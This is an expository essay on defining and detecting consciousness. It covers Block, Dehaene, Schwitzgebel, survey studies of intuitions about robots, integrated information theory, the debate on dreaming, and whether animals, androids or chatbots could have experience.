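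Block then imagined a "superblindsighter", a patient who has learned to prompt himself to guess what is in his blind field. He suddenly knows that there is an X there and can reason about it and act on it, but he has no visual experience of it, so he has access without experience. Block knew of no actual patient like this, but his argument required only that the case make sense. If it does, access and experience are different concepts, even if the two always occur together.

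In his best-known example of the opposite case, you are deep in conversation when, at noon, you suddenly notice a pneumatic drill outside and realize that it has been going for some time. According to Block, you experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. But the example relies on a judgement you make at noon about the morning. You may have first experienced the noise at noon and inferred that the drill must have been running before then. Or you may have had some access earlier, if you had already raised your voice to be heard.

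Block also used a 1960 experiment by George Sperling. Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. When a tone immediately after the flash told them which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. The brain must therefore have briefly held information about most of the grid. Block concluded that people experience more letters than they can report. But they may have experienced only a few letters clearly, along with a vague impression of more, while the rest of the information was still unconscious. De Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider found some support for this in 2009, when they put false letters in the rows that participants did not have to report. Participants often didn't notice and believed they had seen only ordinary letters.

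### Dehaene starts from access

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks Block's distinction misleads scientists. In *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014), he starts from *conscious access*, in which some of the information a person attends to becomes available for her to think about and report. In a typical experiment, he flashes a word on a screen, then a pattern that masks it. If the pattern comes quickly enough, people say they saw no word. With a slightly longer gap, they can read it out. Because the stimulus hardly changes while the report changes completely, Dehaene can compare brain activity in the two kinds of trial. An experimenter could not make this comparison for an experience that nobody has access to, because there would be no way to tell which trials included it.

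This is sound advice about where to begin, and Block could accept most of it. But Dehaene also makes a stronger claim. He expects that the idea of experiences with no role in processing information will one day look as outdated as the life force that biologists once believed in, and his own theory, the global neuronal workspace, identifies consciousness with access. His method does not support this claim, because studying only the experiences people have access to can't show that there are no others, just as a telephone survey can't show that everybody has a telephone. To show that there is no experience without access, Dehaene needs his theory to be right about experience, and defining consciousness as access only assumes that it is.

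### Schwitzgebel's definition by example

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tried to define experience without assuming any theory of it. He was answering the philosopher Keith Frankish, who argues that phenomenal consciousness does not really exist.

Schwitzgebel begins by rejecting the more common kinds of definition. Experience may have no simpler parts, so we may not be able to define it by its parts, as we define a rectangle as a flat four-sided figure with right angles. Any proposed list of parts would also assume that researchers who reject the list are wrong. Researchers don't agree on what experience does, if it does anything, so we can't define it by its function either, as we define a heart as an organ that pumps blood. Synonyms such as "qualia" (a philosophers' word for the felt qualities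 of experience) don't help, because the same dispute arises over their meaning.

The remaining option is to define consciousness by example. People can learn what "furniture" means without an analysis of the concept if they are told that tables and chairs are furniture and doors and sinks are not. Schwitzgebel offers examples of experience in the same way, including the following.

| Positive examples | Negative examples |
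|---|---|
| The coloured shapes you see if you press your palms against your closed eyes | The growth of your fingernails |
| "Happy Birthday" as you imagine someone singing it | Your ability to say what six times four is, before anyone asks |
| Sudden fear after a near-accident on the road | A standing plan to stop for lunch at 11:45 |
| A craving for dessert | A picture that appears for a few milliseconds before a mask covers it, even if it affects what you do later |
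| Dread of a monster in a dream | The smoothness of a desk that you can see but are not touching |

He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. He asks the reader not to look for a cleverer candidate, such as "being conscious within 30 miles of the Earth's surface", which also fits all the cases. Access to a central workspace may fit them too, but it is a scientific hypothesis about the examples, not the first thing that strikes anyone who thinks about them.

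Schwitzgebel reads Searle, Block and Chalmers as also defining consciousness by example, but with too few negative cases. Negative cases help readers identify the feature that the positive cases share. If fingernails were the only negative case, a reader might suppose that this feature was being mental. The sum and the lunch plan rule that out, because they are negative cases that are also mental.

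The definition must also leave disputed cases open, such as whether you feel your feet in your shoes all day or only when you think about them, and whether a snail experiences anything when a finger touches its eyestalk. If "conscious" meant "sensitive to touch", the snail would be conscious by definition, while "able to report its own states by sophisticated introspection" would exclude it by definition. Schwitzgebel therefore keeps such cases out of both lists.

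He acknowledges that being able to wonder about something does not prove much. Before doing the calculation, a student can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis. It never does, because the expression equals (x − 1)² + 1, which is always at least 1. Similarly, people can wonder how experience is related to the brain even if experience turns out to be just a brain process.

This is why he thinks the definition does not commit anyone to a theory. It does not require experiences to be private, impossible to describe, non-physical or infallibly known, and he guesses that none of these is true of every experience. The definition still requires that the positive examples have something important in common, and that readers find one category obvious when they look at the lists. If everything, even fingernails, turned out to have experience, he would try to rescue the definition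 by making it pick out the feature that people wrongly assume the negative examples lack.

### Is there anything in the box?

Pete Mandik doubts that terms such as "phenomenal" and "qualia" mean enough to argue about, and when asked whether qualia exist, he prefers to say "No comment." Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, points out that "phenomenal" is a technical term without an explicit definition. Philosophers explain it as "qualitative", explain that as "feely" or "what-it's-like", and then return to "phenomenal". He thinks ordinary talk doesn't help, because pop stars who sing about what it's like to fall in love give little sign of attributing a special kind of property to their mental states. In later remarks that appear in Closer to Truth's *Mandik's Qualia Quietism*, he adds that some philosophers use "qualia" for properties of experiences, some for the experiences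 themselves, and others for the things experienced.

The charge is fair against definitions that consist of synonyms. It is less damaging to Schwitzgebel's, which uses examples such as pressing your palms against your eyes. Mandik considers whether philosophers could point inward and say "properties like *that*", and he answers with Wittgenstein's story of the beetle. In the story, everyone has a box that only its owner can look into, and everyone calls the contents a beetle, although the boxes might contain different things, or nothing.

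But people who learn the concept from Schwitzgebel's lists can check whether they sort new cases, such as dizziness or the release of insulin, the same way. If they do, that is some evidence that they have learned the same concept, much like the evidence that two people share the concept *pink*. It does not prove that dizziness feels the same to all of them, but the definition does not require that. Mandik himself does not object to "conscious experience" as a phrase for what people can notice about their own perception, for example that they felt the heat of a piece of metal and did not see it.

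Frankish objects that the usual talk of phenomenal consciousness assumes a theory. He calls his own view *illusionism*, which says that experiences seem to have phenomenal properties and that science should explain why they seem to. He argues that if his opponents define phenomenal properties as private, indescribable and known with certainty, then probably nothing has them. If his opponents drop all of those claims, all that seems to be left is people's tendency to make certain judgements about their experiences.

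Some philosophers define experience so that having it involves being aware of it. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, quotes Joseph Levine, for whom qualia "are such as to necessitate awareness of them", and Philip Goff, who says that when you feel a pain you know how it feels. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, uses an example of Daniel Dennett's to show a problem this can raise. A picture flashes on and off with a brief masking image in between, and a patch of it changes colour each time. People can miss the change again and again. If the colour was changing *in their experience* before they noticed, they can be wrong about their own experience. If it was not, experience begins to look like something their judgements create.

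Schwitzgebel can give the first answer, because he never promised that people know their own experiences infallibly. Frankish thinks Schwitzgebel's definition is too thin to describe the special thing that most believers in phenomenal consciousness want to defend, but he welcomes it as a neutral description of what every theory has to explain. For Frankish, that is what we call "conscious experience", and it is an open question whether this involves phenomenal properties or only the illusion of them. So he can count the dream and the fear as positive examples and the fingernails as a negative one, just as Schwitzgebel does. The two disagree about what the positive examples have in common, a question that a definition without a theory was supposed to leave open.

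### A robot, a student and a red box

Psychologists can test Schwitzgebel's claim that one category is *obvious*, because it is a claim about people. Sytsma and Machery's *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010) is the best-known evidence against it. Philosophers often say that anyone who pays attention to their own mind will notice what seeing red and feeling pain have in common. If so, people with no training in philosophy should treat the two alike.

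Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery gave short stories to 603 people online, 372 of whom had majored in philosophy or studied it as graduates. The main character was either Jimmy, a simple robot with a camera, wheels and two grasping arms, or Timmy, a normal undergraduate. In one version, the character had to put a red box in front of a door, and did so. In another, the box gave him an electric shock, and he did not try to move it again. Participants then answered "Did he see red?" or "Did he feel pain?" on a scale from 1 (clearly no) to 7 (clearly yes), with 4 for "not sure".

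| Average answer | Philosophers | Non-philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| The student saw red | 5.90 | 5.98 |
| The student felt pain | 6.44 | 6.15 |
| The robot saw red | 3.48 | 5.15 |
| The robot felt pain | 2.02 | 2.54 |

Non-philosophers tended to say that the robot saw red but did not feel pain. Philosophers tended to deny both, though they were much less sure about red than about pain. The result for non-philosophers has held up in several later studies, according to Wyrwa's *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (2022).

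Sytsma and Machery first suspected that people care whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. In a follow-up, participants were more willing to say that the robot had smelled isoamyl acetate (5.31) than bananas (4.11) or vomit (4.15). Isoamyl acetate smells of bananas, but few people know the name, so most participants had no idea whether the smell was pleasant. Sytsma later gave up this explanation and now thinks that non-philosophers locate colours in objects and pains in the injured part of the body, rather than in the mind.

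One objection is that "the robot saw red" may just mean that it detected the colour. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols let people choose among several descriptions, including "detected green" and "saw green". Only 7 of 25 people agreed that the robot saw green. But only 16 of 28 agreed that the student saw green, and just half said that he detected green, which is strange, since he had picked out the right box. Sytsma concluded in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that something was wrong with the question. He repeated the study with 90 people, and 42% said that the robot "saw blue". When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half of a new group of 100 agreed.

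In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) tried to remove the ambiguity by asking whether the robot *experienced* red, and non-philosophers still tended to say that it did. This does not fully settle the matter because, as Sytsma and Machery noted in the original paper, "an experience" in ordinary English usually means a significant encounter, such as meeting a bear in the woods.

Wyrwa's more basic objection is that seeing red and feeling pain are only two kinds of state, and people may sort them by features other than being experienced. To find out whether people have a general concept of experience, researchers would also have to ask about thoughts, mental images, emotions and other kinds of experience, as well as mental states that nobody experiences. That is more or less Schwitzgebel's list, and no study in Wyrwa's survey covers all of it. Chalmers has suggested that people might have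 separate concepts of what pain is like, what colours are like and so on, without a single concept that covers them all. Some of what philosophers say about ordinary people would then still be true, but this would not help Schwitzgebel, who needs the single category.

The stories about Jimmy also don't separate what a word means from what it applies to. Someone could have the same concept of experience as philosophers and still believe that a robot with a camera experiences colour but not pain. A philosopher who denies that the robot experiences either may be relying on a theory about robots. The two would then mean the same thing by "experience" but disagree about which things have it.

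Besides, Schwitzgebel's claim is about what people pick out after they have seen his lists, and Sytsma and Machery's participants saw no lists. Anthony Peressini came closer to testing this claim in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2014). He first explained to participants that each of us has an "inner life" and that thermostats and bread machines do not. He concluded that ordinary people have a notion of felt qualities, though a more physical one than the philosophers'. Wyrwa discounts the result because Peressini may have taught his participants the concept he was testing for. That is a good objection if the question is whether people already had the concept, but a definition is supposed to teach people a concept. The studies give some reason to doubt that experience is obvious to everyone before any exposure to philosophy, but no reason to doubt that people can learn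 from examples what the word means.

### From pink to snails

Schwitzgebel compares his method to teaching someone the word "pink". You show her a pink pen, a pink shirt and some cherry blossom, along with a few red or pale blue things, and she catches on. The examples give her a concept and a way to apply it, so she can look at a shirt she has never seen before and tell whether it is pink.

The definition by experience lacks the second part, a way to find out whether experience is present. A reader who has worked through the lists can attend to a new sensation of her own and place it among the positive examples. She can do nearly the same with sensations other adults describe to her, if she grants that they have minds like hers. But when she touches the snail's eyestalk and it draws back, she sees only the movement. She knows exactly what it means to ask whether the snail felt her finger,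 but the lists don't help her find out.

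## The argument that a theory must say who is conscious

A person can know what "experience" means without knowing whether a snail has any. The neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2015) argue in *Consciousness* that only a theory can settle such questions. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each of us knows directly only that we ourselves have experience. We have to infer that anyone else does.
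2. We make this inference from behaviour, above all from what people say, and from the brain activity that goes with it. Researchers find out which brain activity matters by studying people who can report.
3. Behaviour and brain activity both become poorer guides as we move from those people to brain-injured patients, infants, other species and machines.
4. So, to decide about these cases, we need a theory of what experience is and which physical systems can have it.

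Following Descartes, Tononi and Koch state a strong version of the first premise, that my own consciousness is the one fact I can't doubt. An illusionist such as Frankish might object, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody observes anyone else's experience. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* describes how people usually infer that others are conscious. You are very similar to me, so the best explanation of your behavior is that you have experiences too. This inference gets weaker the less the other creature resembles me.

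A standard experiment illustrates the second premise. Researchers show a participant's left eye a horizontal red grating and the right eye a vertical green one. The participant sees red for a few seconds, then green, then red again, rather than a mixture, although the images don't change. Researchers compare brain recordings from the red and green periods to find the *neural correlates of consciousness*, the smallest set of brain mechanisms that is sufficient for a particular experience. But they know which period is which only because the participant tells them.

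Francis Crick and Christof Koch launched this line of research in 1990. According to Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, they deliberately left the definition of consciousness open, hoping that discoveries about the brain would make it more precise. Researchers compared cases they already took to be conscious with cases they took not to be. This produced much useful work on humans, but Dror and colleagues think it left unclear which features of the human case are essential.

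A correlate of consciousness found in one group of people may be unreliable in another. The P300, an electrical brain wave that follows an unexpected stimulus, was a popular candidate for a sign of consciousness, but many minimally conscious patients lack it, and so do some brain-injured patients who can communicate. Babies between six and sixteen months have a weaker and later version, but it would be rash to conclude from this that a newborn feels nothing.

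Behaviour is no easier to interpret. A bee has about 800,000 neurons and can learn its way through a maze, which people usually do consciously. But people also do complicated things, such as typing, without thinking about each movement. Tononi and Koch ask whether the bee in the maze is more like a person wondering whether to turn left or more like a typist, which we can't tell just by watching it.

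Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, had already raised the hard case of patients with akinetic mutism, who lie awake with open eyes but hardly move, speak or respond. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, added bats, lizards, fruit flies and a patient diagnosed as vegetative in whom one region of the cortex still works almost normally.

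A correlate of consciousness is a bit like an old tide table. Sailors could predict high water in a familiar harbour long before Newton explained the tides, but they couldn't use their tables to predict it on a coast that nobody had visited.

### Most of the brain's neurons

Tononi and Koch's best example is the cerebellum, which lies at the back of the brain beneath the cortex and has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. People who lose part or nearly all of it walk unsteadily, slur their speech and coordinate their movements badly, but they do not complain that their experience has faded. A much smaller injury to a particular part of the cortex can take away the experience of colour.

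So the amount of experience does not simply depend on the number of neurons, and a list of correlates doesn't explain why the cortex matters so much more than the cerebellum. Tononi and Koch explain the difference with their integrated information theory. They hold that experience requires a system whose parts affect one another so thoroughly that it can't be divided without losing something. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely on their own, whereas the specialized areas of the cortex constantly interact.

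Other theories can explain the cerebellum too. A workspace theorist can say that it does not make information widely available, and a recurrent processing theorist can say that signals there mostly run forwards. So although the cerebellum is a good reason to want a theory, it gives us little reason to choose this one over the others.

The cerebellum example also has a weakness, because its evidence comes from what patients say. The testimony of a patient who has lost her cerebellum shows that the experiences she reports don't depend on it, but not that a working cerebellum has no experience of its own. Tononi and Koch accept something similar elsewhere. They believe that cutting the connection between a patient's two hemispheres leaves a second consciousness that usually can't speak, and that the one that speaks doesn't know about it. To rule out a silent experience in the cerebellum, they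 have to apply their theory to it, so they can't also use its lack of experience as independent evidence for the theory.

### Would a better definition do?

Perhaps we don't need a theory if we can improve the definition. In *Consciousness and Energy Processing in Neural Systems*, Pepperell (2024) tries to combine the two main kinds of definition. He thinks Nagel's definition makes consciousness too private for scientists to measure. The Glasgow Coma Scale gives them something to measure, but misses patients who are conscious but can't respond. Researchers can now send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record how complex the resulting activity is. Pepperell therefore defines consciousness as a system's "intrinsic state of awareness", which shows itself in a complex response to outside stimulation, either in behaviour or in the nervous system.

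A dreaming sleeper lies still, so her behaviour does not qualify her as conscious, but her nervous system may. According to Tononi and Koch, the cortex of a conscious person reacts to a magnetic pulse with widespread and varied activity, whereas in deep sleep or under a general anaesthetic the reaction stays local or becomes monotonous. Sleepers in the REM stage, who are usually dreaming, react much like people who are awake, so Pepperell's definition gives the right answer. But she was dreaming before anyone applied the pulse, so the definition has to mean that she would react in a complex way if stimulated. This is Ryle's idea of a disposition, applied to the brain instead of behaviour. Someone also has to choose the stimulus, because a voice in the bedroom may have little effect on a dreamer. Researchers prefer the pulse because its results match what people report, which they could not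 have learned from Pepperell's definition.

The definition does worse with a complex machine. A driverless car slows down behind a cyclist, waits for a gap in the traffic and pulls out around him. This is a complex behavioural response to outside stimulation. If such a response is enough, we know the car is conscious without having learned anything about whether it has experiences. If the response counts only when it comes from an intrinsic state of awareness, we first have to find out whether the car has such a state. The same problem arises with sleepwalkers, whose purposeful actions don't show whether they are experiencing anything.

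How to define "complex" is also a theoretical choice. Tononi describes a digital camera with a million light detectors, each of which is either on or off. Its sensor has 2^1,000,000 possible states, enough to give every frame of every film that anyone will ever make its own state. But each detector works alone, so the camera would perform just as well if somebody cut the chip into a million pieces. Whether the sensor is complex depends on whether we count its states or the interactions among its parts. Tononi counts interactions because of his theory of consciousness.

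Pepperell offers his definition as a working tool for testing a hypothesis about nervous systems, and it may be good enough for that. But anyone who combines a meaning with a test needs a reason to think that the two go together. Reports supply that reason for humans, but a theory would have to supply it for cars.

### Malcolm and Putnam on dreaming

Some philosophers would say that a theory can't do this job either. If our ordinary way of telling whether a word applies is part of what the word means, a scientist who overrides it is talking about something else. Philosophers debated this point about dreaming around 1960.

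In *Dreaming* (1959), Malcolm held that the criterion of someone's having had a dream is that "upon awaking he tells a dream". A criterion in this sense is more than good evidence, because it gives the word its use. Malcolm thought it made no sense to treat the dream as a separate event in the night that the report might get right or wrong, though he did not say that the dream *is* the report. Chappell, an early critic, called it the book's most paradoxical thesis that we get the concept of dreaming from descriptions of dreams and not from dreaming (*The concept of dreaming*, 1963).

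Sleep researchers seemed to have refuted Malcolm already. In 1953, Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman described periods of sleep in which the eyes move rapidly. People woken during these periods reported a dream in 20 of 27 awakenings. When the same people were woken while their eyes were still, they reported no dream in 19 of 23 awakenings. An observer seemed able to tell from a sleeper's eyes that the sleeper was dreaming.

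Malcolm answered that judging whether someone dreamt by their eye movements would introduce a new concept of dreaming. If a sleeper's eyes dart about but she sincerely says when she wakes that she didn't dream, a scientist who insists that she did is no longer using the word as other people use it. She would have to learn from the scientist whether she had dreamt, though scientists now rely on her to tell them.

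Putnam replied to Malcolm in 1962 with the example of multiple sclerosis, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* explains. Doctors find this disease hard to diagnose because its symptoms resemble those of other diseases and most patients have only some of the symptoms. Suppose neurologists discover that a certain virus causes the typical cases. They could then test for the virus and correct some of their earlier diagnoses. By Malcolm's reasoning, they would then be talking about a different disease, but Putnam thought they would obviously have learned something about the same one.

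The dispute depends on whether dreaming, like a disease, has a nature beyond the signs by which people recognize it. Sleep researchers have treated it as if it does. For years, many of them equated dreaming with REM sleep. The field eventually abandoned this view after others woke people from other stages of sleep and heard many reports of dreams. If the researchers had instead introduced a new concept defined by eye movements, no report from another stage could have counted against it.

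Malcolm also argued that experience during sleep is a contradiction because a sleeper is unconscious. Rosenthal and Weisberg's distinction between conscious creatures and conscious states removes the contradiction.

Putnam seems to have the stronger position, though the history of sleep research supports part of what Malcolm said. Researchers corrected the theory about eye movements to fit people's reports, rather than using the theory to correct the reports. Neurologists who overrule a symptom of multiple sclerosis can point to nerve damage. A sleep researcher who tells a woman who denies ever dreaming that she dreams every night can point to patterns in her brain, but those patterns are evidence of dreaming only because other people with the same patterns reported dreams.

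### Water, gold and pain

Putnam's account works very well for water, which was also Searle's example. Once chemists worked out that water is H₂O, they could show that ice is the same substance and that the clear liquid in a given bottle is something else, and they could say how to look for water on Mars. The theory determined what the word applies to, far beyond the examples from which people had learned it.

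Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, says we believe that water is H₂O because this identity explains so much. For example, water shrinks as it cools, then starts to expand just above freezing, and ice floats. Chemists can explain this if water is H₂O and temperature is the average energy of moving molecules. As the molecules slow down, the bonds between them hold, and they settle into an open lattice that takes up more room than the liquid.

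A theory of consciousness might work the same way, by identifying experience with some physical property that scientists can look for anywhere. Saul Kripke gave a well-known reason to doubt this in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. He argued that if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. It may seem that it could have been, because we can imagine rivers full of some other chemical. But that liquid would only look and taste like water, much as fool's gold only looks like gold.

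Suppose someone claims that pain is the activity of certain nerve fibres. It seems that the activity could occur without pain, or pain without the activity. To explain this impression in the same way, we would have to say that we are imagining something that feels exactly like pain but isn't pain. But anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that people who identify pain with a brain process need another explanation of why the two seem separable, and he doubted that they had one.

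Block believes part of the puzzle disappears if we distinguish properties from our concepts of them. A man with cramp can think of it as "this sudden involuntary muscle contraction", or he can attend to how it feels and think "this thing in my leg". These are two concepts of one cramp. Likewise, the feeling of cramp and a certain oscillation in his brain could be one state of which we have two concepts. Block admits that this doesn't bring us any closer to knowing which brain state it is. He compares us to physicists before Einstein, who had no way of understanding how mass and energy could be the same thing.

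Kripke's argument threatens theories that identify experience with something physical. Even someone who thinks the mind is not physical could accept a more modest theory, that experience only *occurs* wherever a certain physical property does. But the difference between pain and water does limit how far anyone can use any theory to correct us about our own experience. A chemist can tell a prospector that his gold is pyrite, but if a neuroscientist told a patient in agony that she wasn't in pain because her brain lacked the right oscillation, she would be right to reject the theory.

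### The pretty-hard problem

In the 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Aaronson distinguishes two problems. Chalmers's hard problem is to explain why there is any experience at all. Aaronson thinks no scientific theory can solve it, because whatever physical facts a theory cites, we can imagine a world with those facts and no experience. The more modest problem, which he calls the *pretty-hard problem*, is to give a criterion for which physical systems are conscious. He knows of no reason in principle why people couldn't solve it.

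He also complains that much writing on consciousness makes two incompatible claims. One is that nothing is left to explain once we have explained a person's behaviour and brain. The other is that the author's theory explains what is left.

Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, points out that there is no independent "consciousness-meter" against which to check an answer to the pretty-hard problem. In the earlier post, he said that agreement with common sense was more or less the only test. A good theory should imply that most humans are conscious, that dogs and horses are too, though less so, and that rocks, livers and the computers of 2014 are not, or only barely. If it passes, we can then apply it to octopuses and foetuses.

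Aaronson thought integrated information theory failed by this standard. He described a system that only does simple arithmetic on its inputs, and argued that if the theory were true, a large enough version would be more conscious than any human. Tononi sent him a 14-page rebuttal, which Aaronson made public in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi was willing to accept that a simple grid could be conscious, and thought common sense had no authority on the matter.

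Both have a point. Common sense comes from dealing with people and animals, and there is no obvious reason to trust it about grids. But a theorist who rejects it whenever it conflicts with his theory needs another source of evidence. Tononi and Koch propose to test a theory on people, whose experiences we know something about, and then extend it to more remote cases. Block thinks the difficulties arise when the theory is extended.

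### Block's harder problem

Block's example is a slightly adapted version of Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Data's inner states cause one another, and cause his behaviour, in all the ways common sense expects of a human mind. One of these states makes him moan when he is injured and avoid whatever injured him. Physically, though, he is nothing like us. We can suppose that his brain is made of silicon chips.

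Data's similarity to us is a reason to think he is conscious, but a discovery about his physical makeup could weaken that reason. Suppose engineers found that the state that plays the role of pain in Data is of the same physical kind as a state that controls the pituitary gland in humans without our feeling anything. He would behave as before, but we would have less reason to think he feels pain. Block therefore stipulates that Data has no such states. The only remaining reason to doubt that Data is conscious is that he is made of different material, and since we don't know whether the material matters, this difference doesn't justify a belief either way.

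The same effects can have different causes, so even though pain makes us moan, something other than pain might make Data moan. Block compares two computers that carry out the same computations, one with electricity and the other with fluid in pipes. The fluid helps produce the second computer's results, but it doesn't follow that the first computer contains fluid.

Suppose scientists discover that human experience is a certain kind of oscillation in the brain. If Data's chips oscillate in the same way, we will have good reason to call him conscious. If they don't, we still won't know whether all experience requires the oscillation or only human experience does. To find out, we would have to study beings without the oscillation and already know whether they were conscious. According to Block, we lack the evidence to settle this and have no idea what evidence would be enough, though he allows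 that we might some day. He presents this as a problem for anyone who, like him, thinks experience is real and expects it to have a scientific nature. He adds that the octopus raises the same problem in a more complicated form, since it differs from us in both its behaviour and its brain.

This is awkward for Tononi and Koch, because their own premises seem to apply to theories as well as to correlates. If researchers can check a theory only on people who report, why should we trust it more than the P300 in other cases? They can reply that they start from features they take every experience to have, such as being unified, and ask what kind of physical system could account for them, rather than generalizing from human brains. That is a real difference, but our evidence that every experience is unified comes from human introspection, so they still generalize from humans, but at an earlier step.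 Tononi and Koch themselves leave open whether their list of features is correct and complete.

### Is there always an answer?

Everything so far assumes that Data is either conscious or not. David Papineau denies this in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002). He argues that we got our concept of experience from humans, in whom a certain organization always goes together with a certain kind of living brain, and that nothing in how we use the concept determines whether it refers to the organization or the material. Data has the organization but not the material, so there may be no fact about whether he is conscious. "Jade" is arguably a similar case. Chinese craftsmen had carved nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite, a different mineral that looks similar, became common. Their earlier use of the word hardly settled whether jadeite was jade, and people ended up using the name for both.

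Many people find this impossible to believe about experience. They say that experience can be faint or confused, but that surely there either is something it is like to be Data or there isn't. Papineau expects this reaction and attributes it to lingering dualism. If experience were something added to the physical facts, it would have to be either present or absent, but he doesn't think anything is added.

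Integrated information theory suggests a different reply, because something can come in degrees without being vague. Tononi and Koch compare faint experience to matter one degree above absolute zero, which is extremely cold but still contains some heat. If they are right, there is a fact about whether a very simple system has any experience, even if it has hardly any. Whether "conscious" is more like "warmer than absolute zero" or more like "jade" depends on what experience turns out to be.

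In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), Peter Carruthers reaches a conclusion about animals like Papineau's. He thinks global workspace theory is true of humans. Many animals have something like a workspace, but theirs resemble ours more in some respects and less in others. Experience, as we think of it from our own case, seems to be all or nothing, in that there either is something it is like to be in a state or there isn't. In his view, human experience involves no ingredient beyond the workspace that a mouse might have or lack. So he concludes that there is no fact about whether the mouse is phenomenally conscious. He adds that this doesn't matter, because we can still find out what the mouse perceives, wants and tries to avoid.

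The last step will not satisfy everyone who worries about mice, since many want to know whether the mouse *feels* anything when it tries to get away. More importantly for Tononi and Koch's argument, Carruthers relies on a theory. If recurrent processing theory were true instead, a mouse whose visual signals run backwards as well as forwards might clearly be conscious. So the claim that there is no answer for mice itself needs a theory of consciousness to establish it.

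Jacy Reese Anthis makes a more general argument, *consciousness semanticism* (2022). When people ask whether something is conscious, he argues, they assume that "conscious" stands for a precise property. But definitions such as "something it is like" are so vague that they would leave many cases undecided even if we knew every fact about them. He concludes that consciousness, understood as such a precise property, doesn't exist, though he doesn't deny that people see colours or get toothache. On his view, even if we knew everything that an octopus's brain does, we would have to choose a more precise definition to say whether the octopus is conscious. Similarly, biologists know what viruses do, and whether to call them alive is mostly a decision about the word.

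But a vague definition can still pick out a precise set of things. In 1700, nobody could have defined water precisely enough to sort every sample, and "the clear liquid in rivers" doesn't even cover ice. The samples turned out to have a common nature, so there had been a right answer all along. The things we call living, by contrast, share several features that usually go together but sometimes don't. Schwitzgebel's examples, such as the craving for dessert and the dread in a dream, might be like samples of water or like living things. We can't tell which from the wording of the definition, so someone has to find out what the examples have in common. Anthis will be right only if they have nothing precise in common.

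### Sharing a world with an octopus

Murray Shanahan, who works on artificial intelligence and robotics, rejects the first premise, which describes each of us as alone with our own experience and making inferences about everybody else's. Following Wittgenstein, Shanahan thinks that people do not come to treat one another as conscious through such inferences. A girl plays with her sister, fights with her and comforts her, and learns to talk about feelings while doing so, without forming the hypothesis that her sister has feelings. Wittgenstein wrote of another person, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul", and added that he was not of the *opinion* that the man had one.

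In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which is mainly about conversational AI systems, Shanahan applies this to beings that are less like us. He thinks people need to have encountered octopuses in a shared world before we can sensibly talk about octopus consciousness. Someone who spends weeks among them may start to call an octopus curious or wary. Others may come to talk that way too, after hearing her stories and reading scientists' findings. In Shanahan's view, there is no hidden fact behind all this that a theory could discover. A chatbot is a harder case for him because it doesn't share our world in the same way, and he thinks we may have to extend the meanings of our ordinary words.

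This is a believable account of how people learn to talk about experience, but that doesn't make what they say true. People get fond of robot vacuum cleaners and name them. When doctors think a locked-in patient is in a coma, they can't share much of a life with her, but she is still conscious. Shanahan could answer that a relative is often the first to notice that such a patient is conscious, after many hours at the bedside and without any theory.

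Surgery on newborns gives some support to both sides. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with very little anaesthetic, partly because they believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature for pain. Babies' crying suggested otherwise, so here a theory made things worse. But measurements helped to change the surgeons' minds. In 1987, K. J. S. Anand and colleagues showed that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during heart surgery had a much smaller hormonal stress response and fewer complications afterwards. Doctors could take the hormones as a sign of pain because they also rise in older patients who say that they hurt. This inference from people who can report pain to patients who can't was convincing because babies are so much like the rest of us.

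## What theories imply about particular systems

To find out whether a bee has experience, a scientist with a theory of consciousness needs a description of the bee's brain and a property to look for in it. The best-known theories name very different properties. Integrated information theory is the most exact of them because it gives a number to any system, given a full description of its parts and connections.

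### From five axioms to a number

Tononi and Koch start with five features that they believe every experience has, and call them *axioms*. They match each axiom with a *postulate*, a requirement that a physical system must meet to have experience.

| Axiom about experience | Example | Postulate about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic existence: it is real, and exists for the one who has it | "I think, therefore I am" | The system must have effects on itself |
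| Composition: it has structure | You see a book, a blue colour and a blue book | Its parts, alone and in combination, must have effects within it |
| Information: it is one particular way | Total darkness differs from every frame of every film | It must have one specific pattern of causes and effects out of many possible ones |
| Integration: it is unified | Reading "HONEYMOON" is not reading "HONEY" plus reading "MOON" | Dividing the system must destroy part of that pattern |
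| Exclusion: it has definite limits | You see the bedroom but not your own blood pressure | Only the most integrated set of parts counts, and no set that overlaps with it |

The axioms are easier to accept than the step from them to the postulates. Reading "HONEYMOON" may well be a single experience, but that doesn't obviously mean its physical basis is unified in the same way. A choir can produce one chord even if each singer would have sung their own note the same way alone. Tononi and Koch call the postulates assumptions and acknowledge that nobody has proved that the axioms lead to these postulates and no others.

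Two people in conversation influence each other, so together they form a system with some integration. But each brain is much more integrated than the pair, so the fifth postulate implies that there are two experiences and rules out the awkward result of a third that belongs to the pair.

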